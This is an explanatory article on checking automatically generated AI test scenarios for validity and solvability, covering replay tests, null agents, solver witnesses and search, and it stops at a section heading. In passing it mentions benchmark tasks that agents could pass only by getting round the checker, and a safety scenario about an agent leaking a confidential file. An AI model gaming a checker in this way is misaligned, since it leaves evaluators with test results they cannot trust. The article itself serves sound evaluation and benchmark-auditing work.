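# Checking Automatically Generated Test Scenarios for Validity and Solvability

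## What a generated scenario contains and how it can be broken

Developers and outside evaluators assess an AI system by running it on test items and scoring what it does. For a chatbot, an item can be a single prompt. For an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser), an item includes an instruction, some files or a simulated website, tools for acting on them, and a program that checks the outcome. Writing these items by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use programs and language models to write them.

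A *scenario* is one generated test item, and the *tested system* is the model or agent whose behaviour the scenario should measure. Some generated scenarios are broken. For example, the instruction may contradict itself, or the agent may need a password that appears nowhere. A *filter* is the full set of checks that determines which scenarios are kept for use.

### Three ways to generate a scenario

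The simplest generator is a template filled with random values. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a laboratory where a robot arm carries out 35 experiments in physics and chemistry. Each reset draws new hidden physical parameters for the apparatus, so a single template that asks for the concentration of an acid can produce any number of instances, each with its own correct answer. However, template values that are valid individually can conflict when combined. For example, random calendars for five people may leave no hour when all five are free.

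The second way is search, often evolutionary search. A program scores each candidate, drops the worst and replaces them with altered copies of the best. This can produce scenarios that no designer would have thought of, but it doesn't filter out faults that the score doesn't measure.

Language models are the third way to generate scenarios, and in practice people combine them with templates. In *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-4o proposes the parameters and constraints of a test, a second writes the code that samples them and turns them into prompts, and a third checks each prompt for clarity, completeness, consistency and feasibility. The pipeline produced two benchmarks of 2,000 items each, one on scheduling meetings and one on writing long texts under constraints.

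Whichever method they use, evaluators usually generate many candidates and discard the bad ones. The practice comes from game-level generation. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) describes it as generate-and-test, in which a program builds a dungeon, tests whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and builds another if none does. The paper also points out that content a player must get past has to be correct every time, whereas a useless optional weapon does little harm. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) applied playability constraints to levels that grow more complex alongside the artificial agents playing them.

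A test scenario is compulsory content, since the tested system can't skip it. How much a generator has to discard varies a lot by subject. In *BENCHAGENTS*, 93% of the scheduling prompts passed the feasibility check, compared with 73% of the writing prompts, and the pipeline dropped any item that failed any check.

### The parts, and a defect in each

*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines a task by six parts: the instruction, the initial workspace, the available tools, a contract that names the files the agent must produce and the conditions each must meet, a scorer, and a time limit. The contract and the scorer together form the *checker*, which determines whether a run counts as a success. A scenario's limit can be on time or on steps. Many scenarios also come with a *reference solution*, a stored sequence of actions or a program that is supposed to complete the scenario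 and is hidden from the tested system.

Any of these can be faulty. The most common fault in the instruction is probably contradiction. The writing prompts in *BENCHAGENTS* failed their feasibility check partly because the generator tended to combine a constraint on where something appears with an order of topics that made that placement impossible. For example, such a prompt might require a lighthouse in the first paragraph but also require it to come after the harbour, which belongs in the third.

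Puzzle games give the clearest example of a broken starting state. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that one push can therefore make a level permanently unsolvable. That is fair difficulty when the player makes the push, but a level that starts with a needed box in a corner is broken. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) includes unsolvable crate-pushing levels made in a similar way. A program alters a solvable level by moving a crate to an invalid spot, such as a corner, and by adding or removing crates and the slots they belong in.

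Faults in a scenario's tools are harder to notice. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, where a limit on how often an agent could call the sites stopped agents from finishing. The paper's checklist for benchmark builders also has an item on checkers that search a reply for a set phrase. A checker that looks for "approved" will also accept "not approved" unless its author has dealt with negation.

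The reference solution can be wrong too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a collection of agent tasks that contributors submit for review. The audit found tasks where the author's own solution failed when run. Such a failure could mean that the solution is out of date, the checker is rejecting good work, or a file is missing from the package, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

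Many defects also sit between two parts that are each fine alone. The instruction names `report.csv` and the starting state contains `reports.csv`.

Red-team prompts don't fit this list. A red-team prompt is a request designed to draw harmful behaviour out of the tested system, and it has no reference solution. If the prompt asks for a convincing phishing email, the system should decline, and writing the email counts as a failure. Solvability therefore doesn't apply directly. Instead, a harmful response must be possible, and the checker must be able to recognise one. If a prompt is too garbled for anyone to answer harmfully, every model will pass it, however unsafe the model is.

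### Well-formed, solvable and valid

Papers use these words loosely, so it helps to fix them.

- A scenario is *well-formed* if it is complete, consistent in its references, and able to load and run as specified.
- A scenario is *solvable* if some way of acting completes it within the allowed budget, using only the information and tools that the tested system receives.
- A scenario is *valid* if it is well-formed and the checker reports success when, and only when, the tested system has the capability or shows the conduct that the scenario should measure.

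The definition of "valid" combines two conditions from Zhu and colleagues. *Task validity* requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability, and *outcome validity* requires that a positive result from the checker indicate success. Other authors use weaker definitions. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for tool-using agents, a task is valid if it is correct and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

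An unsolvable capability test can't be valid, because even a system with the capability would fail it, but a solvable test can still be invalid. For example, some airline scenarios in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, contain a request that the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. These scenarios are solvable because refusing the request completes them. Zhu and colleagues found that a *null agent*, which does nothing, scored 38% on the airline set, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The null agent can't look up a booking or read a fare rule, so success on the scenarios that require a refusal isn't evidence of either ability.

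Validity is also the hardest of these properties to establish. A program can test whether a scenario loads, and a single recorded run can show that it is solvable. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a scientific visualisation benchmark that adopts the same pair of conditions, relies on an argument for task validity. Its designers drew up a taxonomy of capabilities and annotated every case with the ones it should exercise. The annotations make the designers' intention explicit, but they don't rule out that a system could pass without those capabilities.

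### The lock with no code

Suppose a generator produces a simulated office and an instruction to open a locked cabinet and report what is inside. The lock takes a six-digit code and allows three attempts. The generator picked 418207 and should have left it on a note in the desk drawer, but the note is missing and the code appears nowhere else.

Entering 418207 opens the cabinet. A search program with access to the simulator's internals would find this code, and a reference solution that the generator wrote along with the scenario would contain it and replay without error. But the tested system has no clues to the code, so its chance of success is three in a million and the scenario is not solvable.

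Evaluators conflate several distinct facts about generated scenarios, which are easiest to see in the standard model of an agent's environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes this model. The environment has a true state, the agent receives only observations of it, and the agent's *policy* is a rule that picks each action from the history so far. Below, s\* is the actual starting state, S is the set of all starting states that fit what the tested system receives at the outset, and B is the budget.

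- The goal is *reachable* if some sequence of at most B actions leads to it from s\*.
- The scenario is *solvable* if some single policy leads to the goal within B actions from every state in S.
- A particular model *solves* the scenario if that model's own policy leads to the goal from s\*.

In the office scenario, S contains a million states, one for each possible code. In each state, some sequence of actions opens the lock, so the goal is always reachable. But no single policy works in every state, because a policy with three attempts can cover at most three codes. With the note back in the drawer, the policy "open the drawer, read the note, enter the digits" works in all million states. Because solvability always depends on the budget, allowing a million attempts would also make the scenario solvable without the note, by letting a policy try every code.

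Taken literally, S is too big. It includes offices where the note is false and the keypad is wired backwards, and no policy leads to the goal in all of them. Someone has to decide which possibilities a competent system should handle, and I don't know of a way to automate that decision. Where measurements are noisy, "leads to the goal" also has to mean "leads to the goal with high probability".

The underlying distinction is much older than language models. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1977) combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) gives a small game with the same structure as the lock. Player A makes a hidden move, and player B then knows that some reply wins but not which one, because that depends on A's move. Logicians call B's knowledge that a winning move exists *de dicto*, and knowledge of which move wins,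 which B needs in order to act, *de re*.

A scenario may hide things on purpose. In *EmbodiedLab*, the acid's concentration is neither given in the instruction nor visible on the bench, but the agent can work it out by adding titrant and reading the pH meter. Gao and colleagues count their tasks as solvable because a reference solution succeeds using the same public interface as the agent, without access to the hidden parameters. The reference solution for the cabinet would not meet that requirement.

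A scenario can be solvable even if current models fail it. The strongest of the seven agents in *EmbodiedLab*, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks when it had to control the arm directly. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues similarly distinguish *difficulty*, the effort a solution takes, from *feasibility*, whether a correct solution is reachable and the checker accepts it. Their feasibility is slightly broader than solvability as defined above, which leaves the checker out. They also note that an honest pass by an ordinary agent shows that at least one route exists, but failures, however many, don't show that there is none.

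### When the filter is wrong

A filter makes a *false accept* when it keeps a broken scenario and a *false reject* when it throws away a sound one. The checker inside a scenario also makes errors. Filter errors and checker errors are easy to mix up because many papers call both "false positives" and "false negatives".

| | What it judges | Error of leniency | Error of strictness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
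| Filter | a scenario, before use | false accept: keeps a broken scenario | false reject: discards a sound scenario |
| Checker | one run of a scenario | passes wrong work | fails right work |

The errors are connected because a checker that rejects correct work breaks its scenario, and a filter that lets that scenario through has made a false accept.

A crude playability test can reject solvable levels and accept unsolvable ones. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) trains a program to build levels for Lode Runner, a game in which the player collects gold. A simple automatic player scores each level by searching for all the gold it can reach from the start under simplified rules. By this measure, only 22.67% of the original game's levels are playable. If people can finish all the original levels, as the designers presumably intended, a filter built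 on the measure would wrongly reject more than three quarters of them. The measure also ignores the order in which the player collects the gold and the possibility of getting stuck, so it would accept a level where each piece is within reach but picking up the first traps the player. The paper acknowledges this and calls the measure "perceived playability".

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. When human annotators judged 50 writing prompts from *BENCHAGENTS*, the model-based feasibility check matched their judgments 76% of the time. The remaining 24% could be broken prompts that the check let through or good ones it would have discarded, and these two errors have quite different consequences.

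A false accept corrupts the result, and in a capability test the broken scenario usually makes the tested system look incapable. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed, all of which would appear as zeros on a leaderboard. Only 78 remained candidates for real difficulty. Of the other 47, the reference solution failed in 14, infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures in 8, 4 could be passed only by getting round the checker, and 21 had too little evidence in the record to classify. On one task, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work. Even for the 78, the evidence is fairly thin, since the record holds only one run of the reference solution for 53 of them.

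In a safety test, the same kind of fault makes the system look good. Suppose a scenario tests whether an agent will forward a confidential salary file to an outsider. If the generator didn't create the file, no agent can leak it, and every agent gets a clean result. This is arguably worse than the capability case, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising zero than a clean safety record. Later audits of several published benchmarks found such faults.

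A false reject narrows the test. *A Matter of TASTE* says a benchmark needs coverage and difficulty as well as validity, and a strict filter can reduce both. Discarding the contradictory prompts in *BENCHAGENTS* was right, but it presumably also left fewer prompts that combine constraints on position with constraints on order, and any sound prompt of that kind that the check wrongly discarded widened the gap. Long and unusual scenarios are probably the most likely to be wrongly rejected, since each check has more chances to make a mistake on them. The final score then describes how the system does on scenarios that are easy to verify. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have well-established ways to evaluate the correctness of generated environments, while the study of their diversity and complexity lags behind. False rejects are also harder to notice, because an evaluator has to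 sample the discards to find them, whereas a broken scenario that gets through produces odd runs that somebody can spot.

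## Checking the files and replaying a known solution

Before any check that needs a language model, a filter should run ordinary programs that read a scenario's files or run it once or twice, because these take little time and cost almost nothing. *A Matter of TASTE* first applies four fixed rules, then has a language model review the task, and finally simulates a full conversation. A task that fails one check never reaches the next.

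### Reading the files

A *schema* is a formal description of what a file must contain and what type each value must have. A program can compare a scenario with its schema and reject it if the instruction is missing, or if the time limit is written as "ten" where the schema requires a number. A reference check then takes every name that one part of the scenario uses and looks it up in the part that should define it. This catches mismatches such as the one between `report.csv` and `reports.csv`.

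*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with a fairly thorough set of these checks. The generator writes tests for assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with a user's email, calendar and other services. A language model writes each scenario as one structured file containing the instruction, the tools, the data to load and weighted scoring rules. A function then applies twelve checks in four groups.

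| Group | What the function requires |
| --- | --- |
| Structure | all required fields; at least three scoring rules, all of supported types; weights that sum to between 0.95 and 1.05; at most 55% of the weight on a language-model judge (65% for tasks about files) |
| Safety rules | at least one, of a supported type; every tool that a safety rule names exists |
| Services and tools | every service exists; every tool matches a real function of its service; a task meant to span several services uses at least two |
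| Consistency | no action is both forbidden and required; the scenario supplies every workspace file it mentions |

The function collects all the problems in one list. If the list isn't empty, the generator tries again, up to three times, and then discards the scenario.

Some of these rules are design preferences. A scenario with a single yes-or-no success condition can be sound, but this function would reject it for having too few scoring rules. That does little harm while the generator follows the same rules, but the function would wrongly reject many scenarios from another source.

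ClawEnvKit also checks that a scenario covers the request it started from. A language model first splits the request into actions, objects and constraints. The validator then requires each action to appear among the tools and in the scoring, and each constraint to have a rule that enforces it. Each object must appear in the loaded data, the instruction, or the rubric for the judging model. The rule for objects is loose, because if the instruction for the locked cabinet mentioned an access code, the code would count as present even if no file contained the digits. ClawEnvKit leaves such faults to a single language model call, which looks for impossible tasks and for scoring criteria that depend on information the agent can't access.

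Li and colleagues report that 100% of ClawEnvKit's scenarios are valid. They count a scenario as valid if every scoring rule can execute and the weights sum to one, which is only part of being well-formed. The pipeline's own structural validator also produced this figure after the pipeline had discarded scenarios that failed validation, so it could hardly have been lower. The time and cost figures are more informative. The pipeline produced 1,040 scenarios in 18 hours for $80 in model fees, or about a minute and eight cents each.

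### Building the scenario and repeating a run

A scenario can pass every check on its files and still fail to start. Most agent scenarios run in a *container*, a sealed package with its own files and installed programs, so the next check is to build that container from scratch on a clean machine. A generator may work in the same container for hours, and the scenario can come to depend on a file or program that an earlier step left behind. A clean build reveals such dependencies, as well as downloads that are no longer available.

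The filter should then start every simulated service and send it a request. ClawEnvKit confirms that all services respond before it launches an agent. When its generator writes a new service, the validator starts the service and tries its functions before adding it to the library. Without these checks, a build fault later looks like a failure of the system being tested, as infrastructure faults did in Terminal-Bench 3.

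Next, the filter performs the same actions twice from the same starting state and compares the results. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cockpit in which language models handle emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The same starting snapshot and tool calls always produce the same final state, so anyone can replay and audit a run. Most environments are probably less strict, because the result can depend on the clock, random numbers, the network, or a language model that does part of the scoring.

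ClawEnvKit's simulated services return random errors on 25% of calls to test whether an agent recovers. A fixed sequence of three calls with no retries would avoid an error only 42% of the time (0.75³), and a sequence of ten would do so less than 6% of the time. A filter that replayed a stored solution under these conditions would reject most sound scenarios. To avoid this, it would have to switch the errors off, fix the random seed, or use a solution that retries. Identical runs can also get different scores, because ClawEnvKit substitutes a score of 0.5 when it can't reach the judging model.

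Rare faults take many repeats to find. If a correct sequence of actions fails one time in ten, three runs have a 27% chance of including a failure, and reaching a 95% chance takes 29 runs. Varying a likely cause on purpose is often less work. For example, moving the clock forward a month would expose the fault in a scenario whose instruction mentions "next Saturday" but whose data covers a single week.

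### Removing duplicates

Even when a duplicate scenario works, it gives the skill it tests extra weight in the final score, and if the original has a fault, the fault counts twice. Language models often repeat themselves. In an experiment in *A Matter of TASTE*, GPT-6 Luna wrote 100 sequences of tool names for an airline's customer service, and only 56 were distinct. The paper's sampler, described below, produced 68 distinct sequences out of 100.

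Exact copies are easy to find by direct comparison. ClawEnvKit instead shows the generating model the names of the last ten scenarios. This method is weaker because the model can still repeat an older scenario or reuse any earlier task under a new name.

To identify near-copies, TASTE uses an edit distance, the smallest total weight of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tools into another. An insertion or deletion has a weight of 1. Replacing a tool with one that does a similar job, such as a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights, has a weight of 0.33. Other substitutions have a weight of 0.66 if both tools read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. The program groups 2,000 sequences into as many clusters as the benchmark needs tasks, 50 for the airline domain and 114 for each of the other two. From each cluster, it keeps the sequence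 with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster.

This method favours typical sequences by design, so it rarely keeps a sound but unusual one. It also compares only the names of the tools, so it would treat two bookings that use the same tools in the same order as identical, even if a tight budget made one much harder.

### Isolation from real systems

A well-formed, solvable scenario can still be dangerous to run. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its agents reach real organisations. A filter should therefore check that the scenario is isolated before any agent acts in it, even in a trial run.

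The most direct way to check that a running container is isolated is to have a program inside it try to contact an outside address. The attempt must fail. This is better than reading the configuration, since someone may start the container with different settings. A second program can search the files for working passwords and access keys.

Invented names also need checking, because a generator may give a made-up company a web domain that somebody owns. One of TASTE's examples gives a customer an email address at a domain that internet standards reserve for documentation, so no message could reach a real person. An example in the ClawEnvKit paper sends mail to a project manager at an ordinary-looking company domain. The simulated mail service keeps the message inside the test, but if someone connected the scenario to a real mail server, the message would be sent to that domain.

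ClawEnvKit's containers run with the network disabled, but about 50 of its 1,040 scenarios use a service that fetches live web pages. If the network is off, the agent can't fetch the page and the task may be unsolvable, but if the service can reach the internet, the scenario isn't isolated. A filter can detect this conflict by comparing each scenario's list of services with its network setting.

Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the data. The cockpit's tools for weather reports, airport information and notices to pilots all return stored records. This also keeps the scenario the same from month to month, although the records become outdated.

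### The replay test

The checks so far establish that a scenario loads, but not that anyone can complete it. If it comes with a reference solution, the filter can test that directly:

1. Run the checker on the starting state. It must return failure.
2. Carry out the reference solution from the starting state.
3. Run the checker again. It must return success.

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) applies this test to 4,504 generated tasks. A language model writes each task as a small database, tools that read or change it, an instruction, a reference solution and a checker.

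The simplest task in its spa-booking family has a ten-entry database that lists the spa's services, therapists and appointments. Each therapist has a set of specialities and is either available or not. Two more fields, which the agent's tools don't show, hold the target customer and service for the checker. The three tools list the services, list the therapists and book an appointment. The instruction comes from a customer called Sarah, who wants a Swedish massage with any available massage therapist and doesn't want to be asked to choose.

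The checker returns 1.0 if it finds an appointment in the target customer's name, for the target service, with the status "booked". Otherwise it returns 0.0. The reference solution is three tool calls.

| Step | Change to the database | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | | 0.0 |
| List the services | none | 0.0 |
| List the therapists | none | 0.0 |
| Book appointment A1 for Sarah, with service S1 and therapist T1 | adds one appointment | 1.0 |

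The replay test runs the checker only at the start and the end. The two values in the middle can be inferred because listing things doesn't change the database.

The two results rule out different faults. If Sarah already had the booking, the checker would return 1.0 on the starting state and the filter would reject the task. The filter would also reject a task whose checker always reports success. If the generator had left the target fields empty, the checker would return 0.0 whatever the agent did, so the task would pass the starting-state check but fail the replay. The replay would also fail if service S1 didn't exist, if therapist T1 were unavailable, or if the booking tool crashed.

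Replaying a known solution takes a few function calls and needs no language model. In Terminal-Bench 3, doing this before release would have flagged about one in nine of the tasks that no agent had honestly passed.

A replay also gives a rough check on the step budget, because a stored solution that takes more steps than the agent is allowed doesn't show that the task can be solved within the limit. Prime Intellect's hardest tasks have reference solutions of 20.5 calls on average. ClawEnvKit designs its tasks to take at most 20 rounds of tool calls, so many tasks of similar length would exceed that limit unless the agent made several calls in one round. The budget also has to leave room for exploratory calls, which a reference solution doesn't include.

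ClawEnvKit's scenarios consist of an instruction, a tool interface and scoring rules. They have no reference solution to replay, and the only evidence that a task is feasible is the language model's assessment.

### The null agent and the safety rule

Running a null agent, which does nothing, tests more than running the checker on the starting state. A full run also includes whatever happens automatically during the scenario, and the checker may score the agent's final message as well as the state of the files. The null agent should fail, and running it takes almost no resources.

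Yuan and colleagues run a null agent and a reference solver on every candidate task. The null agent, which only submits, must get a goal score of 0, and the reference solver must get a goal score of 1 without breaking a safety constraint at any point in the run. The benchmark's 73 tasks have 259 such constraints in total, taken from the aircraft manufacturers' handbooks. For example, after an electrical fire in a Cessna 172S, the pilot must not let outside air into the cabin until the fire is out.

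To see why the second condition matters, suppose a task's goal is to have the cabin vents open at the end, opening them during a fire is forbidden, and the generator omitted the rule that the extinguisher puts out the fire. The simulated fire then never goes out. A reference solution that opens the vents reaches the goal, so an ordinary replay would accept the task. But every run that reaches the goal, including the reference solution, opens the vents during the fire. AeroCopilotBench counts a run as a success only if it meets all the goals with no violation, so no agent could succeed. ClawEnvKit's check for contradictions would miss this because it looks for a required action that is always forbidden, and opening the vents is forbidden only during a fire.

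When scores are graded, a null agent can score above zero. ClawEnvKit's formula multiplies a safety term, which is 0 or 1, by the sum of 0.8 times completion and 0.2 times robustness. Robustness is the share of injected errors from which the agent recovered, and it defaults to 1 if there were no errors. An agent that makes no calls meets no errors and breaks no safety rule, so it scores at least 0.2. A scoring rule that rewards the absence of certain words would raise its score further. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at a default threshold of 0.5. A filter for these scenarios should require the null agent to score below that threshold, since it can't require a zero.

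The null test also rejects scenarios where doing nothing is right, such as τ-bench's airline requests that the agent must refuse. One way to keep them is to pair each with a version in which the agent must act. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generates such pairs to test whether agents know when to stop. Both tasks in a pair have the same instruction and tools, but in one something essential is missing or forbidden. An agent gets credit for the pair only if it completes the feasible task and declines the other, so a null agent gets none.

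### What a replay misses

A replay shows that the goal is reachable, but the scenario may still be unsolvable if the reference solution uses facts that the tested system never sees, such as the code to the locked cabinet.

The spa task has the same weakness, although the task itself is fine. The booking call hard-codes the identifiers S1 and T1, so the replay would still succeed if someone deleted the two calls that look them up. It would also succeed if a bug made the tool for listing services return an empty list, as long as the service was still in the database. An agent would then have no way to learn the Swedish massage's identifier.

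A replay can't detect a misunderstanding that the solution and the checker share, either. In Prime Intellect's pipeline, the same language model writes both. If it had mistaken S1 for the Swedish massage when S1 was a facial, it could have put S1 in both the target field and the booking call. The checker's score would still go from 0.0 to 1.0 as required, but every agent that booked what Sarah asked for would fail. A replay also can't show whether the checker would accept a wrong booking, because it runs only one solution, which is supposed to be right.

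A harder task in the same family shows how replaying a known solution could miss a small mismatch. The customer wants three treatments. Prime Intellect describes the budget as $195, but the printed instruction gives $200. If the checker enforces the lower figure, an agent that does what the customer asked and spends $198 would fail. Replaying a reference solution that costs $190 wouldn't reveal the problem, because $190 is under both limits.

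Sometimes it isn't clear whether a fact is hidden. AeroCopilotBench takes its rules from the aircraft handbooks, and its reference solver presumably follows them. The tested models don't get the text of the emergency procedures or a tool for looking it up. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs by four models and found that in 39.1% of them the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook. In one, a model restoring power after an electrical fire left the standby battery off because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. On 20 tasks from the procedures where several models made the same kind of mistake, the strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 40% of the time, versus 80% on a comparison set.

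These tasks are solvable if the system may use knowledge from training, but not if it may use only the instruction and the tool outputs. The handbooks are public, so a model may well have been trained on them. Allowing that knowledge seems fair for a benchmark meant to test aircraft-specific knowledge. But testing whether a model can carry out a procedure it has been given would require adding the handbook to the tools, and replaying a known solution would not reveal that need.

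### A solver without the answers

The remedy in *HERA* is to get the solution from something in the same position as the tested system. After one language model has proposed a task, the pipeline goes through these steps:

1. It fixes the checker's rules from the description of the task and the environment, before anyone attempts the task.
2. A separate solver, GPT-5.6 Sol, starts in a fresh copy of the environment. It receives only the public instruction, the tool definitions and whatever its own tool calls return.
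3. A controller records every call and reply, the final answer and the resulting state. If the run succeeds, this record is the *witness*, a concrete demonstration that an agent can complete the task through the public tools.
4. The pipeline replays the record from the starting state and checks that it succeeds again. It also gives the checker some wrong or incomplete results, which the checker must reject.

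If a task fails, the pipeline either revises and retests it or rejects it. The checker should be written before the solver runs, because one written afterward could simply match whatever the solver did.

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the agent must find the weather station nearest to an outdoor job in Los Angeles and decide whether the forecast requires a postponement. The recorded run has five calls. The first looks up the city and returns a county code and a forecast identifier. The second uses the county code to get the identifiers of two stations, and the next two get the stations' coordinates. The last uses the forecast identifier and returns a temperature of 93°F, no chance of rain and winds of at most 10 mph, all within the limits in the instruction. Every identifier in the run comes from an earlier reply. In the locked cabinet example, the solver would search the drawer,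 find nothing and fail, so the pipeline would not accept the scenario.

A program can do part of this without a solver by going through a reference solution and checking that each value in a call appears in the instruction or in an earlier reply. In the spa task, "Sarah" is in the instruction, S1 is in the list of services, T1 is in the list of therapists, and the agent can choose the appointment number. The digits 418207 appear nowhere, so the program would flag the cabinet scenario. The check would wrongly flag a value that the agent has to calculate, such as a total price, and it would accept a value that appears earlier by coincidence. It still takes little enough compute to run on every scenario, and the flagged ones can then go to a solver.

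A witness is much stronger evidence than a replayed reference solution, but a solver can succeed by guessing. The identifiers S1 and T1 are easy to guess, so an agent might book the massage without looking anything up, and its run would then be little evidence that the lookup tools work. To guard against this, a filter can replace the identifiers with random ones and run the solver again. This comes closer to testing the definition of solvable, which requires one policy that works whatever the hidden values are.

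The pipeline can also reject sound tasks because GPT-5.6 Sol can't do them, which removes some of the hardest items from the benchmark. For the versions that an agent should decline, Luo and colleagues require a specific reason why the task can't be completed and a search for other permitted routes, not just a failed attempt.

Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can complete a task once and still fail it fairly often. When they later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on their final benchmark with a basic setup, it completed 78.3% of the 60 feasible tasks. The comparison with its earlier successes isn't exact, because they had revised the tasks by hand in the meantime.

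### Building backwards from a solution

A generator can also start with the solution and build the scenario around it. In Sokoban, a program can begin with every box on its marked square and pull the boxes away one step at a time. Reversing those moves always gives a sequence of pushes that solves the level. For the locked cabinet, a generator can begin with the actions "open the drawer, read the note, enter the digits", and then create the drawer, note and lock they require.

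*A Matter of TASTE* builds customer-service tasks this way. It starts with a sequence of tool names, such as "look up the customer, look up the reservation, search for flights, change the flights". In one call, a language model invents a situation that would require those tools in that order and writes the customer's instructions. In another call, it creates the database records. The program then applies its four rules, which require that every argument has a value, that every record the calls refer to exists, that the database fits its schema, and that the whole sequence runs successfully. Reachability is not quite automatic, because the language model can still get the records wrong.

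Most random sequences of tools make no sense, such as cancelling a reservation and then modifying it. TASTE learns which combinations to avoid by keeping two tables of counts. The first records how often each tool followed each pair of preceding tools in sequences that a language model judged plausible. The second records this for sequences the model judged implausible, but only at the places where the model found a problem.

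The sampler chooses the next tool based on the last two. It calculates each candidate's share of the counts in each table, after adding 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero. It divides the plausible share by the implausible share and raises the result to a power. The probability of choosing a tool is proportional to this number.

Suppose there are ten tools, and the plausible and implausible tables each have ten observations for the current pair. Tool A accounts for eight of the plausible observations and one of the implausible ones, and tool B accounts for two of the plausible observations and nine of the implausible ones. The ratio is 8.1/1.1, or about 7.4, for A, and 2.1/9.1, or about 0.23, for B. The other eight tools have never appeared in this position, so each has a ratio of 1. With a power of 1, the sampler picks A 47% of the time, B 1.5% of the time, and each untried tool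 about 6% of the time, so it rarely picks a tool that has mostly failed but still tries new ones. With a power of 3, it would pick A 98% of the time. TASTE starts training with a power of 3 and lowers it towards 1 over 3,000 attempts, updating the tables with the judge's verdict on each new sequence.

In the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences when the program picked tools uniformly at random. Starting the tables with sequences from an existing benchmark, without further training, raised this to 16.7%. The fully trained sampler reached 86.7%. Part of the gain came from the table of implausible sequences, which added 20 percentage points after 800 attempts.

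These percentages show how often a language model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash prompted for the task, judged that a sequence could arise in a realistic situation. The sampler was trained on the same model's verdicts, so it would also have learned any mistakes that model makes consistently. The sample may have been only 30 sequences, since all three percentages are multiples of one thirtieth. If so, 26 of 30 were accepted, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The improvement over random choice is still too large to be chance.

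A plausible sequence of names needs much more work to become a sound task, and most of the money goes to these later steps. Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per domain, while writing, hardening and verifying cost about $2.50 per task. The total was $725. In one of the later steps, an agent attempts each task with partial hints, because the rules can't show that the customer's instructions contain enough information.

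Building backwards can also produce contrived stories, because the language model has to supply a reason for every call in the sequence. In one of TASTE's retail tasks, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times. She asks the second time to make sure she didn't miss anything, and the third time because, she says, she closed the list by accident. A program that checks whether the tools exist and the calls succeed would not reject this task.

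## Searching for a solution when none is supplied

When a scenario has no reference solution, a program can sometimes find one by searching. The program needs a three-part model of the scenario. A *state* records everything that can change, such as where the agent is and what it holds. An *action* turns one state into another, and may be available only in some states. A *goal test* determines whether a state counts as success.

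The simplest method is *breadth-first search*. It begins with the starting state, lists every state that one action can produce, then every new state that two actions can produce, and so on. It never lists the same state twice. The search can end in three ways:

| How the search ends | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| It reaches a goal state | The goal is reachable, and the actions that led there are a plan |
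| It runs out of new states | No plan exists in the model |
| It runs out of time or memory | Nothing |

A filter that treats a timeout as proof of impossibility will wrongly reject sound scenarios, and most of them will be large ones.

### A key and a locked door

In the two grids below, the agent starts at A and must reach G, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right. It can't enter a wall (#). It picks up the key (K) by stepping on it, and it can enter the door (D) only while holding the key.

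```
Solvable        Unsolvable

A . # .         A . # K
. . D .         . . D .
. . # .         . . # .
K . # G         . . # G
```

A state consists of the agent's cell and whether the agent has the key, so there are at most 16 × 2 = 32 states.

In the first grid, the search reaches the key after three moves, the door after seven and the goal after ten, by which time it has listed 20 states. Breadth-first search tries shorter plans before longer ones, so ten moves is the minimum. With a limit of nine moves, the scenario would be unsolvable.

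In the second grid, the agent can visit the eight cells on the left without the key. Every move from these cells leads to a state already on the list, so the search stops after eight states, which shows that no plan exists, whatever the budget.

These verdicts depend on what the state records. If the programmer left the key out of the state, the search would list each cell only once. In the first grid, it would reach the key, skip the cells leading back to the door because they were already listed, and wrongly report that the grid is impossible.

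*A\** (pronounced "A star") is a faster method. It first explores the states where the number of moves made so far plus the estimated number remaining is lowest. On a grid, the estimate can be the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the estimate is never too high, A\* finds a shortest plan. But when no plan exists, A\* usually has to explore every reachable state, as breadth-first search does, so it saves little work on unsolvable scenarios.

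*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports a test in which an A\* agent solved 88.4% of 250 generated levels, with up to five attempts per level, so 221 levels have a known solution. Each of the other 29 may be unsolvable, or the agent may have missed a solution. The repeated attempts suggest that the agent's search was not exhaustive, because an exhaustive search of a fixed model would give the same answer every time.

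### How quickly the states multiply

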